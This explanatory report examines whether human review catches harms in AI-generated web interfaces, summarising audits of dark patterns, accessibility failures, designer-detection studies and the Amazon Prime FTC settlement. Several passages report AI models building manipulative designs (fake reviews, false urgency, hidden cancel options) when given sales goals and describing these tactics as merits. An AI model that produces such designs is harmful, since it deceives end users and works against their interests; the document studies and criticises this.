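# Human oversight as a safeguard against harm in AI-assisted product development, and who is accountable

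## What is human oversight of AI-made products supposed to achieve?

In digital product development, human oversight means that a person examines what an AI system has produced and can change, reject or stop it, before or after release. The products are websites, apps and other software for which AI systems now generate part or most of the code, interfaces and text. The people who examine this output are mostly practitioners, meaning the designers, developers, product managers, testers and accessibility specialists who make the product.

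A common argument for human oversight is that AI systems produce interfaces that trick users or shut out disabled people, automated generation lets these harms through, and practitioners catch them, so practitioners must review the work and answer for what ships. Each of these claims could be true while the next is false. For example, a developer may not notice a deceptive design, or may notice it but lack the authority to remove it.

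### How much of the work AI does

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) reports that he was counting code that engineers had approved, so the figure already includes human oversight. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives earlier figures of 25% for 2024 and 50% for the autumn of 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Both companies sell AI coding tools and reported these figures themselves.

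Developers' estimates of their own work are lower. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that the self-reported share was 47% in the 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming software. The same survey found that 90% of professional developers use coding agents at work at least once a week (Gulf News, *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work*). A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task by itself, editing files and running code. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives an average estimate of 42% for 2025, from a survey of 1,149 professionals by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. That figure includes code that AI had only "significantly assisted".

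Counts that don't rely on people's memory are scarcer. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of US Python functions on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and less in other countries. GitHub's own data show that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March (summarised in Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, submitted for review before it is merged, so this figure includes some changes that never reach a product.

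These numbers cannot be averaged because they measure different things, and none of them separates interface code from the rest. But even the lowest is high enough to make who checks the output a practical question.

### Dark patterns

The designer Harry Brignull popularised the term "dark pattern" from 2010 onwards for interface designs that steer or trick users into choices against their interests. Some writers prefer "deceptive design". Academics and regulators then drew up lists of their own, often with different names for the same trick, until Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, sorted 262 entries from these lists into one hierarchy. It has five broad strategies at the top, 25 more concrete approaches beneath them and 35 specific interface tricks at the bottom. The five strategies, with an example of each:

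- *Interface interference* favours some actions over others through the look or layout of the screen. In a "false hierarchy", "Accept all" is a bright button and "Reject all" is a grey link, although the two options should stand side by side.
- *Forced action* makes users do something extra before they can go on. A shop that leads customers to believe they need an account to buy a pair of socks is using "forced registration".
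- *Social engineering* exploits common biases and the wish to follow social norms. "Confirmshaming" words the refusal so that it embarrasses the user: "No thanks, I like paying full price."
- *Sneaking* hides, disguises or delays information that would have changed the user's mind. With "hidden costs", a service fee appears on the last screen of the checkout.
- *Obstruction* makes a task harder than it needs to be. The "roach motel" is easy to get into and hard to get out of, like a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end.

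Gray and colleagues define a dark pattern by its effect on the user's ability to make a free and informed choice, whatever the designer intended. This matters for AI-made pages because a product manager can ask for a page and get one containing a dark pattern that no one intended.

The definition still leaves room for dispute. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, had AI models generate parts of online shops, and four annotators with a background in interaction design labelled the results using this ontology. The annotators disagreed a lot at first and reached good agreement (0.82, where 1 is perfect) only after several discussions and with more precise written criteria. Practitioners usually review pages without such discussions or criteria.

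### Accessibility failures

Accessibility is the degree to which disabled people can use a product. A blind person may use a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display. Someone with a tremor may use a keyboard instead of a mouse. An accessibility failure is a flaw that keeps such people from using the product, such as a button without a label that a screen reader can read.

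Most accessibility laws refer to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body. WCAG sets out testable criteria at three levels, A, AA and AAA, and laws commonly require AA. One criterion requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Another requires that users can operate practically everything on the page from a keyboard.

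The same body publishes ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a set of HTML attributes that describe to screen readers what an interface element is and does. The attributes don't add any behaviour. If a developer builds a "button" out of a plain text container and gives it the ARIA role of button, the screen reader will announce a button, but pressing Enter will do nothing until the developer writes code for that. A page can therefore have extensive accessibility markup and still be unusable.

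Dark patterns and accessibility failures require different things of a reviewer. A dark pattern often improves someone's sales or retention figures, so removing it may mean arguing with that person. Accessibility failures rarely benefit anyone, but they persist because people who can see the screen and hold a mouse don't run into them.

### Code review and sign-off

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change before it becomes part of the product, then approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) trace the practice from the formal inspection meetings of the 1970s, through pair programming, in which two developers work on code together, to today's written comments on pull requests. The 100 developers they surveyed at five companies spend a median of about three hours a week on code review. Review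 catches defects and spreads both knowledge of the code and responsibility for it through a team.

Reviewers mostly look at code, though, and a person can approve a change without opening the page that the code draws.

Sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, which work must have before it ships. In a small team, approval of the pull request may be the only sign-off. A larger company may also require a signature from a head of product, a lawyer or an accessibility lead.

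### An invented example: the cancellation page

Suppose a company sells monthly coffee subscriptions, and its team is using a coding agent to build a page where members can cancel. A person could intervene at six points.

1. The product manager writes the prompt: "Build a page where members can cancel their membership. Keep churn low." (Churn is the share of customers who leave.) She could drop the second sentence, or add that cancelling must take no more steps than joining and that the page must meet WCAG at level AA.

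2. The agent generates the page. It lists the benefits that the member will lose and warns that the current price may not be available to anyone who rejoins. A large green button reads "Keep my coffee coming". Below it, in small pale grey type, stands "Continue to cancel", which leads to a box whose only option is "Pause membership". The grey words fall short of the required contrast, and since the agent built them from a plain text container, a keyboard user cannot reach them at all. The developer who ran the prompt sees the result first, and could reject it or rewrite it.

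3. The developer opens a pull request. A colleague reads the code and could refuse to approve it. In some companies software gets there first: at Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on Claude reads proposed changes before they can merge.

4. A tester clicks through the page and an accessibility specialist, if the company has one, tries it with a keyboard and a screen reader. Either could send it back. But a tester who checks the page against the brief will find that it does what the brief asked.

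5. The head of product signs off, or declines to.

6. The page goes live. Complaints reach customer support, and the weekly report shows fewer cancellations. Someone could take the page down on the strength of the complaints. Someone else could read the report as a success.

The tactics in the second step are realistic. Chen and colleagues asked four models for a membership-cancellation component for a shop's website, with sales goals in some runs and without them in others. The results included lists of lost benefits, designs that offered a pause instead of a cancellation, and a warning about promotional prices.

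At a start-up, one developer may handle all six points of intervention, writing the prompt, glancing at the result, approving his own change and releasing it the same morning. At a big company, six people who don't know each other may handle them, and each may assume that another has checked the page properly.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the case for oversight runs like this:

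1. Generated work contains harms that the generator does not flag.
2. Practitioners can recognise these harms.
3. Practitioners have the time and the authority to stop them.
4. Therefore practitioners should answer for what ships.

The last line is strictly the conclusion, but it is also a premise because it adds the assumption that whoever could have stopped a harm should answer for it.

To find out whether generated work contains such harms, researchers can have models build many pages from ordinary prompts and count the flaws. Ideally, they should also count the flaws in human-made pages. If people make the same mistakes just as often, the work still needs review, but the use of AI is no extra reason for it. Developers may not get a warning about these harms from the model, but its explanations can offer clues. When Chen and colleagues had each model explain its design choices, the explanations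 for red buttons often included the aim to "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales", which describes the tactic but presents it as a merit.

The useful measure of recognition is the detection rate, the share of the faults present that a reviewer finds. Calculating it requires knowing the faults beforehand, usually because an experimenter planted them. Being able to define confirmshaming is much weaker evidence that a designer will recognize it. A good score from participants who knew they were hunting for faults is also much weaker evidence, because people at work tend to accept a machine's output with too little checking, a tendency called automation bias. Chen and colleagues point out that a sign-up form that lacks a privacy notice is harder to fault than one with something wrong on the screen, because the user must already know what ought to be there.

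Evidence about time is fairly easy to gather by tracking how much work each reviewer gets and how long they spend on it. Authority is harder to observe because it shows when someone objects, so assessing it calls for a record of objections and their outcomes. A team that has never blocked a release may have had no reason to, or may have learned that blocking releases is unacceptable.

Whether practitioners should answer for the product is a question of fairness and law that no experiment can settle, but the facts still matter. It would be hard to justify blaming the coffee company's developer for a trick that she could not have spotted, or for one that she reported and her manager kept. Some of the developers whom Dorner and colleagues surveyed expected human review to continue partly because it protects the organisation from lawsuits, and the researchers add that tools cannot bear responsibility.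 That seems right, but the responsibility need not fall on the reviewer. It could also fall on the employer, the manager who wrote the brief or the company that sold the model. Gulf News reports a JetBrains manager's view that "developers and companies" remain responsible for the final software, which leaves open how much responsibility each has.

Much of the confusion here comes from treating responsibility, accountability and liability as the same thing. A person is morally responsible for a harm if they contributed to it by choice or neglect, with enough knowledge and control for blame to be fair. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome and to bear its consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to pay a penalty.

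For the cancellation page, responsibility, accountability and liability could easily fall on different parties. The product manager who asked for low churn might be responsible, the head of product who signed off might be accountable, and the company might be liable. Everyone involved might also have had a fair excuse, and no person might seem to meet the conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

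## How often does AI-generated interface code contain dark patterns?

When Chen and colleagues had four AI models build parts of online shops, 55.8% of the results contained at least one dark pattern and 30.6% contained two or more. This supports the premise that AI-generated work contains harms someone needs to catch. But the rate depends heavily on what the researchers asked the models to build and what annotators agreed to call a dark pattern. It also doesn't show that AI does worse than people.

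### The audit of 1,080 components

The four models were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each built 15 common parts of a shop's website, such as a banner for current deals and an order-tracking panel. The researchers wrote three versions of the instructions, one with no stated goal, one with the goal of serving business interests such as larger orders and returning visitors, and one with the goal of good usability, with efficient tasks, clearly visible functions and little friction. Each model built each part six times under each version, which gives 4 × 15 × 3 × 6 = 1,080 components.

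The table counts each component twice, once under its model and once under its instructions.

| | Components | With a dark pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 270 | 125 | 46.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 270 | 151 | 55.9% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 270 | 163 | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 270 | 164 | 60.7% |
| User interests | 360 | 168 | 46.7% |
| No stated goal | 360 | 189 | 52.5% |
| Business interests | 360 | 246 | 68.3% |

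The 52.5% figure is a better guide for a developer who types a plain request than the overall 55.8%, because the overall figure gives equal weight to three kinds of instruction.

Compared with the neutral instructions, business goals raised the rate by 15.8 percentage points, far more than chance would explain, and the number of separate dark patterns from 294 to 504. Interface interference, meaning tricks of look and layout, made up 83% of the extra patterns. The instructions didn't call for any trickery. The coffee company's product manager gave the same kind of instruction when she wrote "Keep churn low" in her prompt, and she probably thought of it as an ordinary business goal.

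The rate was 5.8 points lower with the usability instructions, but that could be chance, since a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight even if the instructions made no difference. Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the effect was weak because usability and persuasion use the same techniques. A model that follows a rule about high visibility and strong contrast may well produce a sales banner in vivid gradients.

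DeepSeek-V3 produced dark patterns significantly less often than Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other differences between models could be due to chance. The two models with the highest rates are both reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make a model better at deception. Two models are weak evidence for that, especially since GPT-4.1's rate doesn't differ significantly from either of theirs.

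The rate of dark patterns depended far more on the type of component than on the model. Every deal banner contained a dark pattern, compared with 5.6% of search panels (4 of 72). Rates were also high in forms for creating an account and for joining or cancelling a membership, and close to zero in order tracking. The average over all 15 kinds of component is therefore a poor guide to any particular project. A team using one of these models to build promotions would get dark patterns almost every time, while a team building search and delivery tracking would rarely get one.

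Chen and colleagues had found much the same ranking in a smaller audit, *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (2025). (An LLM, or large language model, is an AI system that writes text and code.) Four older models built 312 components, and 37% contained a dark pattern. Dark patterns appeared in 92% of newsletter sign-ups and 88% of discount offers, but rarely or never in search bars and order tracking. The high-risk components are mostly those that can gain the company a sale, a subscriber or personal data. Reviewers could sensibly start with these, though the same research group ran both audits and may have carried some of its judgements from one to the other.

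### What the annotators counted

The figures rest on the judgement of the four annotators, because no instrument measures dark patterns. They settled doubtful cases by reading the models' rationales for choices such as colours and button labels alongside the rendered components. Their final agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.82.

Alpha compares the disagreement that annotators actually show with the disagreement that random labelling would produce:

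α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 0.82 means that the annotators disagreed 18% as much as they would have by chance. A component can have several labels, so two annotators can partly disagree. If one marks a false hierarchy and hidden information, and the other marks only the false hierarchy, they share one of two labels, so their disagreement counts as half.

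A high alpha shows that the annotators applied the same rules, but those rules could still be too strict or too lenient. Annotators who discuss their differences until they agree will get a high alpha even if outsiders would set a different threshold.

The annotators counted some uses of colour as manipulation, influenced by rationales that mentioned creating urgency and boosting sales. This is reasonable when colour hides an alternative, as on the coffee company's cancellation page, where a customer in a hurry may easily miss the option she came for. A single red "Buy now" button on a product page is harder to condemn, because it hides nothing and is familiar to shoppers. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the designs changed what users did.

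Chen and colleagues report that many of the deceptive instances came to light in the rationales rather than in the code alone. This creates a further difficulty, because Gray and colleagues' definition depends on the effect on the user, and shoppers never see a rationale. A rationale is evidence about intention, and not very good evidence, since a model's explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the design. But it can reveal how a component is meant to behave, which a still image can't show. For example, it can show that a sign-up box is supposed to appear before the visitor has seen any products.

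The 2025 audit gives a better idea of how mixed the labels can be. Among the things that its three designers counted were:

- 41 components, mostly sign-up forms and other pop-ups, without a button to close them;
- 24 newsletter or membership forms without terms of service or a privacy policy;
- 19 messages such as "flash sale" that gave no end date;
- 10 countdown timers;
- 10 displays of positive customer reviews with no explanation of how anyone had selected them;
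- 8 offers of a discount or similar benefit for signing up.

Few people would defend a pop-up that nobody can close, but many shoppers would consider 10% off for joining a mailing list a fair exchange. The designers disagreed about whether to count such offers, and they settled the remaining disputes by majority vote.

Some of these faults may also come from the test's design. The researchers asked for one component at a time, so a privacy policy missing from a component might have appeared in the footer of a complete page. In the 2025 audit, they also told the models to imitate real shops closely and to write finished text instead of placeholders. A model has no information about when a sale ends, so any deadline it puts on a banner is made up. That deadline deceives people only if the team doesn't replace it with a true one before release.

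Both audits would miss some dark patterns because the components they examined contained no JavaScript, the language that makes web pages respond to the user. A static component would not reveal a timer that restarts whenever the visitor reloads the page, or a cancellation process that keeps returning to its first step. The published figures are not enough to determine whether the audits count too many dark patterns or too few.

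The rise from 37% in the first audit to 55.8% in the second is not evidence that models got worse, because the researchers changed the models, the list of components and the classification, and added the rationales. The rate for deal banners rose from 67% to 100% between the audits. Differences between components or instructions within one audit are more reliable than either overall rate, because the same annotators applied the same rules to both sides.

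### Whether better instructions help

If a sentence about business goals makes dark patterns more common, a sentence about ethics might make them rarer. Chen and colleagues tested this in a second study with DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models with the lowest and highest rates in the first. They chose six kinds of component, two from the top of the ranking, two from the middle and two from the bottom, and wrote three new sets of instructions:

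- a single sentence telling the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative design;
- six rules that spell out what deception is, such as not making an interaction harder than it needs to be;
- twelve rules based on human values, which include protecting users' privacy and economic interests, ensuring informed consent and helping users feel calm and in control.

Each model built each component six times under each set, which produced 216 new components. For comparison, the researchers reused the matching 144 components from the first study. The table shows how many components contained at least one dark pattern.

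| Instructions | DeepSeek-V3 (of 36) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 36) | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | 17 | 22 | 54.2% |
| User interests | 22 | 19 | 56.9% |
| Avoid deception | 18 | 17 | 48.6% |
| Definition of deception | 17 | 16 | 45.8% |
| Human values | 17 | 11 | 38.9% |

The values-based rules produced the lowest rate of dark patterns, 15.3 points below the rate under the neutral instructions. All of the improvement came from Gemini, whose count halved, while DeepSeek's did not change. The differences across the five sets of instructions were not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but with only 72 components per set, a test can easily miss a real improvement of this size.

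The rationales suggest that the values might have worked by guiding specific design decisions. Gemini and DeepSeek used a "View Details" button instead of "Buy Now" to support informed consent, and a neutral colour scheme with less clutter to promote calm. Instances of interface interference fell from 43 under the neutral instructions to 26 under the values-based ones, and forced action fell from 15 to 6, but social engineering stayed at 11. The values-based instructions may therefore have changed how the components looked and what they required of users without making the models less likely to use false urgency or social pressure.

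Adding such rules to a prompt takes a team very little effort and is worth doing because it might help. But even with the best rules, nearly four in ten components still contained something the annotators counted as a dark pattern.

### Whether people do any better

Human designers invented all these tricks and used them widely on the web before AI wrote any of its code. The best-known count is in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built a program that visited popular English-language shopping sites, added products to the basket and went as far as the checkout. It collected text from about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 sites. Software then grouped similar phrases, and the researchers searched the groups by hand for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 of the sites (11.1%).

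It is tempting to set this beside the 55.8% and conclude that AI is five times as bad. But one figure is a share of sites and the other a share of components. A site consists of many components, and a single dark pattern anywhere on it is enough to put the whole site in the count. If a site has *n* components and each has an independent chance *p* of containing a dark pattern, the share of sites with at least one is

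1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each site had ten components, a 1.2% chance of a dark pattern per component would be enough to put at least one on 11.1% of sites. At the 52.5% rate for models given no stated goal, practically every site would have one. Real components aren't independent, because a shop that uses one trick is likely to use another. Still, converting to per-site rates makes AI look far worse than comparing the percentages directly does.

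The two teams also looked for different things, which affects the comparison in the opposite direction. Mathur and colleagues analysed only text, so they missed most tricks that rely on colour, size or position. They didn't examine home pages, search pages or account-creation pages, and in a trial on 100 product pages, their program reached the checkout from 66. They call 11.1% a lower bound for these reasons. Chen's annotators considered button colours and could read a designer's rationale beside each page, and nobody knows what share of the sites in Mathur's study they would have marked.

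Chen and colleagues also conclude that AI models use more interface interference and forced action than human designers do, and less social engineering. In the models' components, interface interference made up about 58% of the strategies that annotators recorded, and social engineering about 16%. On the human-made sites that Mathur and colleagues studied, three types of social engineering accounted for almost three quarters of all instances: low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393) and notices about what other shoppers were doing (313). They recorded only 25 cases of visual interference.

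Most of this contrast could come from the methods. A text search will find "Only 3 left" but miss a pale "No thanks" button. Mathur's program didn't visit account-creation pages, where forced registration often appears, but Chen's models had to build them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that isolated components also leave little room for the notices and testimonials that surround a product on a full page.

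Many of the human-made sites didn't write their own notices about other shoppers either. Mathur and colleagues traced the notices to 22 outside suppliers, whose software ran on 1,066 of the shops. One supplier had a page titled "Fake it till you make it" advertising that it could create fake orders. A shop that installs such a plug-in today will get the same notices whether a person or an AI model wrote the rest of its pages. An audit or a team reviewer that checks only AI-generated code would miss them.

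The evidence shows that AI models often produce dark patterns without being asked to, but not whether a human designer with the same brief would produce fewer. A fair comparison would mix the generated components with the same 15 components from existing shops and give them to annotators who don't know which are which. Neither team did this. The existing evidence is enough reason for a company to check its AI-generated sign-up form, but a claim that AI has made the web more deceptive would also need the comparison.

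### Newer tools and models

The models in the 2026 audit date from 2024 and 2025. Their makers have since released newer ones, for which there doesn't yet seem to be a comparable count. The old results don't clearly show whether newer models would have higher or lower rates, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in the first study but also improved most when the instructions changed.

Many people now build whole products by "vibe-coding", describing what they want in everyday language and accepting much of the resulting code without reading it closely. *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (Lin, 2026) proposes an audit of the tools made for this, covering coding agents such as Cursor, generators of visual components such as v0, and website builders for beginners such as Framer AI. Each tool would produce 50 designs for each of four kinds of prompt (neutral, business-oriented, creative and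 openly manipulative), for 600 designs in all. The manipulative prompts would ask for a cancellation process that makes leaving as hard as possible. The paper has no results yet.

The plan would fix one weakness of the earlier audits, because it would weigh dark patterns by severity instead of only recording whether a design contains one. Each instance would receive between 0 and 5 points, and a tool's score would be the total across its designs. Shaming a user who declines an offer would receive 1 point, and slipping an item into the basket would receive 5. A tool whose designs contained ten instances of shaming and two of slipping items into the basket would score 10 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 20.

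The scale wouldn't resolve the argument over red buttons, though. Lin gives all interface interference 3 points, so an overly bright button could count against a tool three times as much as an insult. Under the plan, people would examine only the designs that software had already flagged for signs such as faint text, unequal buttons or phrases like "offer expires". A sign-up form with no explanation of what happens to the user's data might never reach a human reviewer, because the software would have nothing on the screen to flag.

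In the meantime, a team can measure the rate for its own tools. It could agree on what counts as a dark pattern, generate the same sign-up form twenty times with its usual prompt, and check each form. If none of the twenty contains a dark pattern, the true rate for that form and that prompt is probably below about 14%. Most teams look at only one result before they move on, and a single clean result is very weak evidence that the rate is low.

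## Do the people building a product notice dark patterns, and can they stop them?

In experiments, ordinary users miss about half of the dark patterns they see, and the few professional designers tested don't seem to do better. There is much less evidence on what happens after a designer objects.

### Building a shoe shop with ChatGPT

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) had 20 people build web pages for an imaginary shoe shop with the free version of ChatGPT. Half made a catalogue that included the shop's own sneaker, "The Schu", and the other half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked ChatGPT for two revisions that would make customers more likely to choose The Schu or to sign up. Participants had to write the prompts in their own words and could not edit the code by hand.

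The researchers kept only sessions with neutral prompts, which stated a goal and let ChatGPT decide how to achieve it. Participants could ask ChatGPT to get more people to buy the product, but could not ask for a bigger button or use words such as "force". The prompts were neutral in the sense that they did not request trickery, but they still had a commercial aim, much like the business-goal instructions in Chen and colleagues' audit.

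Six of the 20 first-round pages contained dark patterns. By the third round all 20 did, with an average of five per page and a maximum of nine. One catalogue began with an animated banner for the Schu and ended with fake reviews, low-stock warnings, limited-time offers and a comparison table full of invented data.

Some of the labels are debatable. Of the 101 instances on the final pages, 30 fall into four categories the researchers added to Gray and colleagues' list, including discounts (18) and putting a product first on the page (6). Putting a shop's own shoe at the top of its page is hardly deceptive, though a discount from a price that never existed is. The study also had no comparison group that asked for revisions without a sales goal, so part of the increase may have come from pages gaining content with each round.

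In all 20 conversations, ChatGPT gave only one mild caution, that a pre-ticked newsletter box needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions". But its replies often described the tactics openly. One listed "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof", which gave anyone who read it a fair clue to the tactics on the page. The researchers also gave the prompts from five sessions to two other models. Gemini 1.5 Flash put zero to two dark patterns on each final page, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet put two to six. Claude once added a warning about ethics and the law, but it had already built the aggressive tactics that the warning covered.

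Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their final page. The two dissatisfied participants complained that it looked dated or that parts didn't work. When the researchers asked directly about the morality of the design, only four participants raised concerns about its effect on customers, such as fake reviews or needless urgency. Yet 17 held the person who wrote the prompts, in this study themselves, responsible for any consequences. Two others blamed the shop owner who gave the instructions.

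These answers don't show what share of participants can spot dark patterns, because the researchers never asked them to look for any. Some participants clearly noticed something manipulative or deceptive and didn't mind. One was very satisfied because he doubted that anyone could "manipulate the customers further". Another called the design legitimate while mentioning that it "invents fake reviews".

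The sample is also weak evidence about professionals. Seventeen of the 20 participants rated themselves competent or better at web development, but 15 called themselves novices or advanced beginners on deceptive design. Three of those 15 raised concerns, as did one of the five who claimed more knowledge. The proportions are the same, but the numbers are far too small to show that knowledge makes no difference.

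The researchers recruited these people through a crowdsourcing site for their programming knowledge, regardless of their jobs. The shop had no real customers, and the median session lasted 40 minutes. The researchers also discarded sessions in which people specified buttons and colours, as a professional designer probably would. The study shows that people with web skills can ask for more sales, get a page full of dark patterns and be happy with it, but not how often that happens in a company.

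### Noticing when asked to look

Two earlier experiments tested whether ordinary users recognise dark patterns. In *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020) showed 589 people 30-second videos of three mobile apps, two of which contained a dark pattern. Before anyone mentioned manipulation, viewers first rated each app and could explain their rating. Only 7% of the 366 people who wrote a comment referred to a dark pattern.

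The researchers then asked whether the video had contained any "malicious design". For the apps that did contain one, 55% of the answers were "no", 20% were "not sure" and 25% were "yes". When the researchers revealed which design they had meant, only 24% of those who had answered "yes" or "not sure" said that it was the one they had spotted. Participants therefore reported spotting the intended design in roughly one viewing in nine.

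Viewers did worst on a shopping app that added insurance to the basket by default, where 14% answered "yes". They became more attentive after the first video, once they knew what the researchers would ask. Reviewers at work may be more like the people who wrote those first comments, because reviewers asked to check that a page works haven't been asked to look for manipulation. But they can click through the page, which may reveal more than a short video.

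Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, gave a stricter test to 406 people, representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnic origin. The test used ten redesigned screens from real services, nine of which contained dark patterns. Participants saw each screen for 10 to 40 seconds, then had to describe any element that might influence their behaviour. They knew in advance that some screens contained no such element.

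| Main tactics on the screen | Fully recognised | Partly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| High-demand and limited-time messages | 84% | 11% |
| Confirmshaming | 71% | 2% |
| Hidden information and false hierarchy | 54% | 4% |
| One-sided framing and confirmshaming | 53% | 19% |
| Auto-play of the next episode | 49% | 11% |
| Trick question and pre-selected option | 40% | 9% |
| Pre-selected option and one-sided framing | 38% | 11% |
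| Hidden information and trick question | 16% | 20% |
| Several consents behind one button | 14% | 36% |

The detection rate averaged 47% across the nine screens. People were good at noticing messages that pressured them but often missed hidden information and choices already made for them. The screen for disabling an account, the closest match to the coffee company's cancellation page, had the second-lowest rate. A reviewer who relies on feeling pressured would probably catch a countdown timer but miss a vague consent button.

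Experts may not be much better than ordinary users at recognising dark patterns. *How Well Do Experts Understand End-Users' Perceptions of Manipulative Patterns?* (Keleher, Westin and colleagues, 2022) compared 115 ordinary users with 27 experts, mostly researchers who study manipulative design. Everyone read a definition and then judged six screenshots. The users recognised about half of the manipulative ones. The experts did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 27 experts, the study could easily have missed a real advantage.

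More than half of the experts also found no dark pattern in a screenshot where different units of measure made prices hard to compare. The researchers accept that such judgements are subjective, with no absolutely correct answer. Chen and colleagues' annotators likewise needed several discussions before they agreed.

The experts also predicted that users would describe the screens in much more negative words than users actually chose. A reviewer who approves a trick because they think everyone will see through it may be overestimating the customers.

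### Professional designers with an AI tool

Ye, Hu and colleagues, in *When Designers Meet GenAI*, come closest to testing whether practitioners catch dark patterns in AI-generated work. They recruited 17 professional interface designers in the United States who had already used AI design tools. The designers worked in Figma Make, which turns a written description into an interactive design. Each received two of eight tasks, such as designing a cookie banner or an account deletion page, and could revise their prompts until they were satisfied. One designer completed only one task, which left 33 designs, and the researchers found dark patterns in 27 of them.

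Only four of the designers said they had heard of dark patterns. The interviewer explained the idea to the others, with an example, and then asked all the designers whether they could see any in their own designs. Thirteen saw none. When the interviewer pointed out specific dark patterns to these 13, five agreed, two agreed in part and six disagreed. Three of the five who agreed said they would keep the dark patterns anyway.

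This result does not establish a 24% detection rate for professionals, because the sample is small and the researchers decided what counted. To avoid leading the designers, they also defined dark patterns neutrally, as designs that "may influence users' decisions in ways they did not intend". That definition could describe many ordinary designs, and it omits the deception that most people would look for.

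Some of the disagreements between the designers and researchers are reasonable. Three designers defended extra steps before account deletion, such as asking for the password again, because people delete things by accident. One confirmation protects users, but a series of confirmations and questions can wear them down, and people can disagree about how many are too many.

Other defences were weaker. Five designers said a brighter "Accept" button was good practice because different colours help people tell the buttons apart. This explains why the buttons should differ, but not why the bright one is always the one that benefits the company. Another designer accepted the same kind of emphasis because "we see it everywhere".

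A reviewer who regards a design as normal won't report it. But review worked in at least one case in the study. A designer realised that a page for requesting personal data would supply it in JSON, a format meant for software that many people can't read, and changed the prompt to ask for plain text. Once someone wants to remove a dark pattern, a one-sentence instruction can be enough. Other designers suggested telling the tool not to pre-select an option or to give two buttons similar colours.

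### When a designer objects

Some designers do not want to object to dark patterns. Ye and colleagues interviewed one who had deliberately hidden the "Reject all" option on a cookie banner to collect more data about shoppers. Another saw no need to consider people who delete their accounts, because "they're no longer our users". A manager who wanted low churn would not have to overrule either designer.

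*Privacy Starts with UI* (2026) describes designers as frequently under pressure to increase engagement or data collection, and suggests that they may come to treat dark patterns as normal through familiarity and reuse. Krauß and colleagues cite interviews by Nelissen and Funk (2022) in which some designers blamed clients who would not change their requirements, or felt that they owed it to their employer to "do as they're told". It is hard to tell how much these designers were constrained and how much they were making excuses, since a designer who was happy with a manipulative page would also have a motive to blame the client.

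Another department may also make the decision. One designer in Ye's study recalled that the company's lawyers had decided the product didn't have to ask for users' consent during the process, as long as users could opt out afterwards. The team then designed the product to meet that legal minimum.

Objections can succeed. A designer in the same study discovered that a "For You" panel created by the marketing team displayed slow-selling products as if they were personal recommendations. After the designer reported the problem, the company changed the panel to show real recommendations. But this is one designer's recollection, and it doesn't include how much revenue the company gave up.

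None of these studies counted designers' objections or tracked what happened to them. The premise that practitioners have the authority to stop dark patterns is therefore much less well tested than the premise that they can recognise them. The records needed to test it are inside companies, which have little reason to share them.

### The Amazon Prime case

In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a Federal Trade Commission case about Prime, its paid membership programme. The FTC (2025), the main US consumer-protection agency, had alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people without their consent and "knowingly made it difficult for consumers to cancel". Of the $2.5 billion, $1 billion is a civil penalty and $1.5 billion is for refunds.

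The FTC also brought its case against two executives, senior vice president Neil Lindsay and vice president Jamil Ghani. It accused them of knowingly misleading consumers, according to Willkie's *FTC reaches historic $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon for deceiving customers* (2025). The FTC therefore alleged that people with authority over the product knew what it did.

A jury trial began on 22 September and ended in a settlement three days later, before the jury reached a verdict on what the executives knew. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the court had already rejected some of the defence's arguments, including a claim that the law was too vague.

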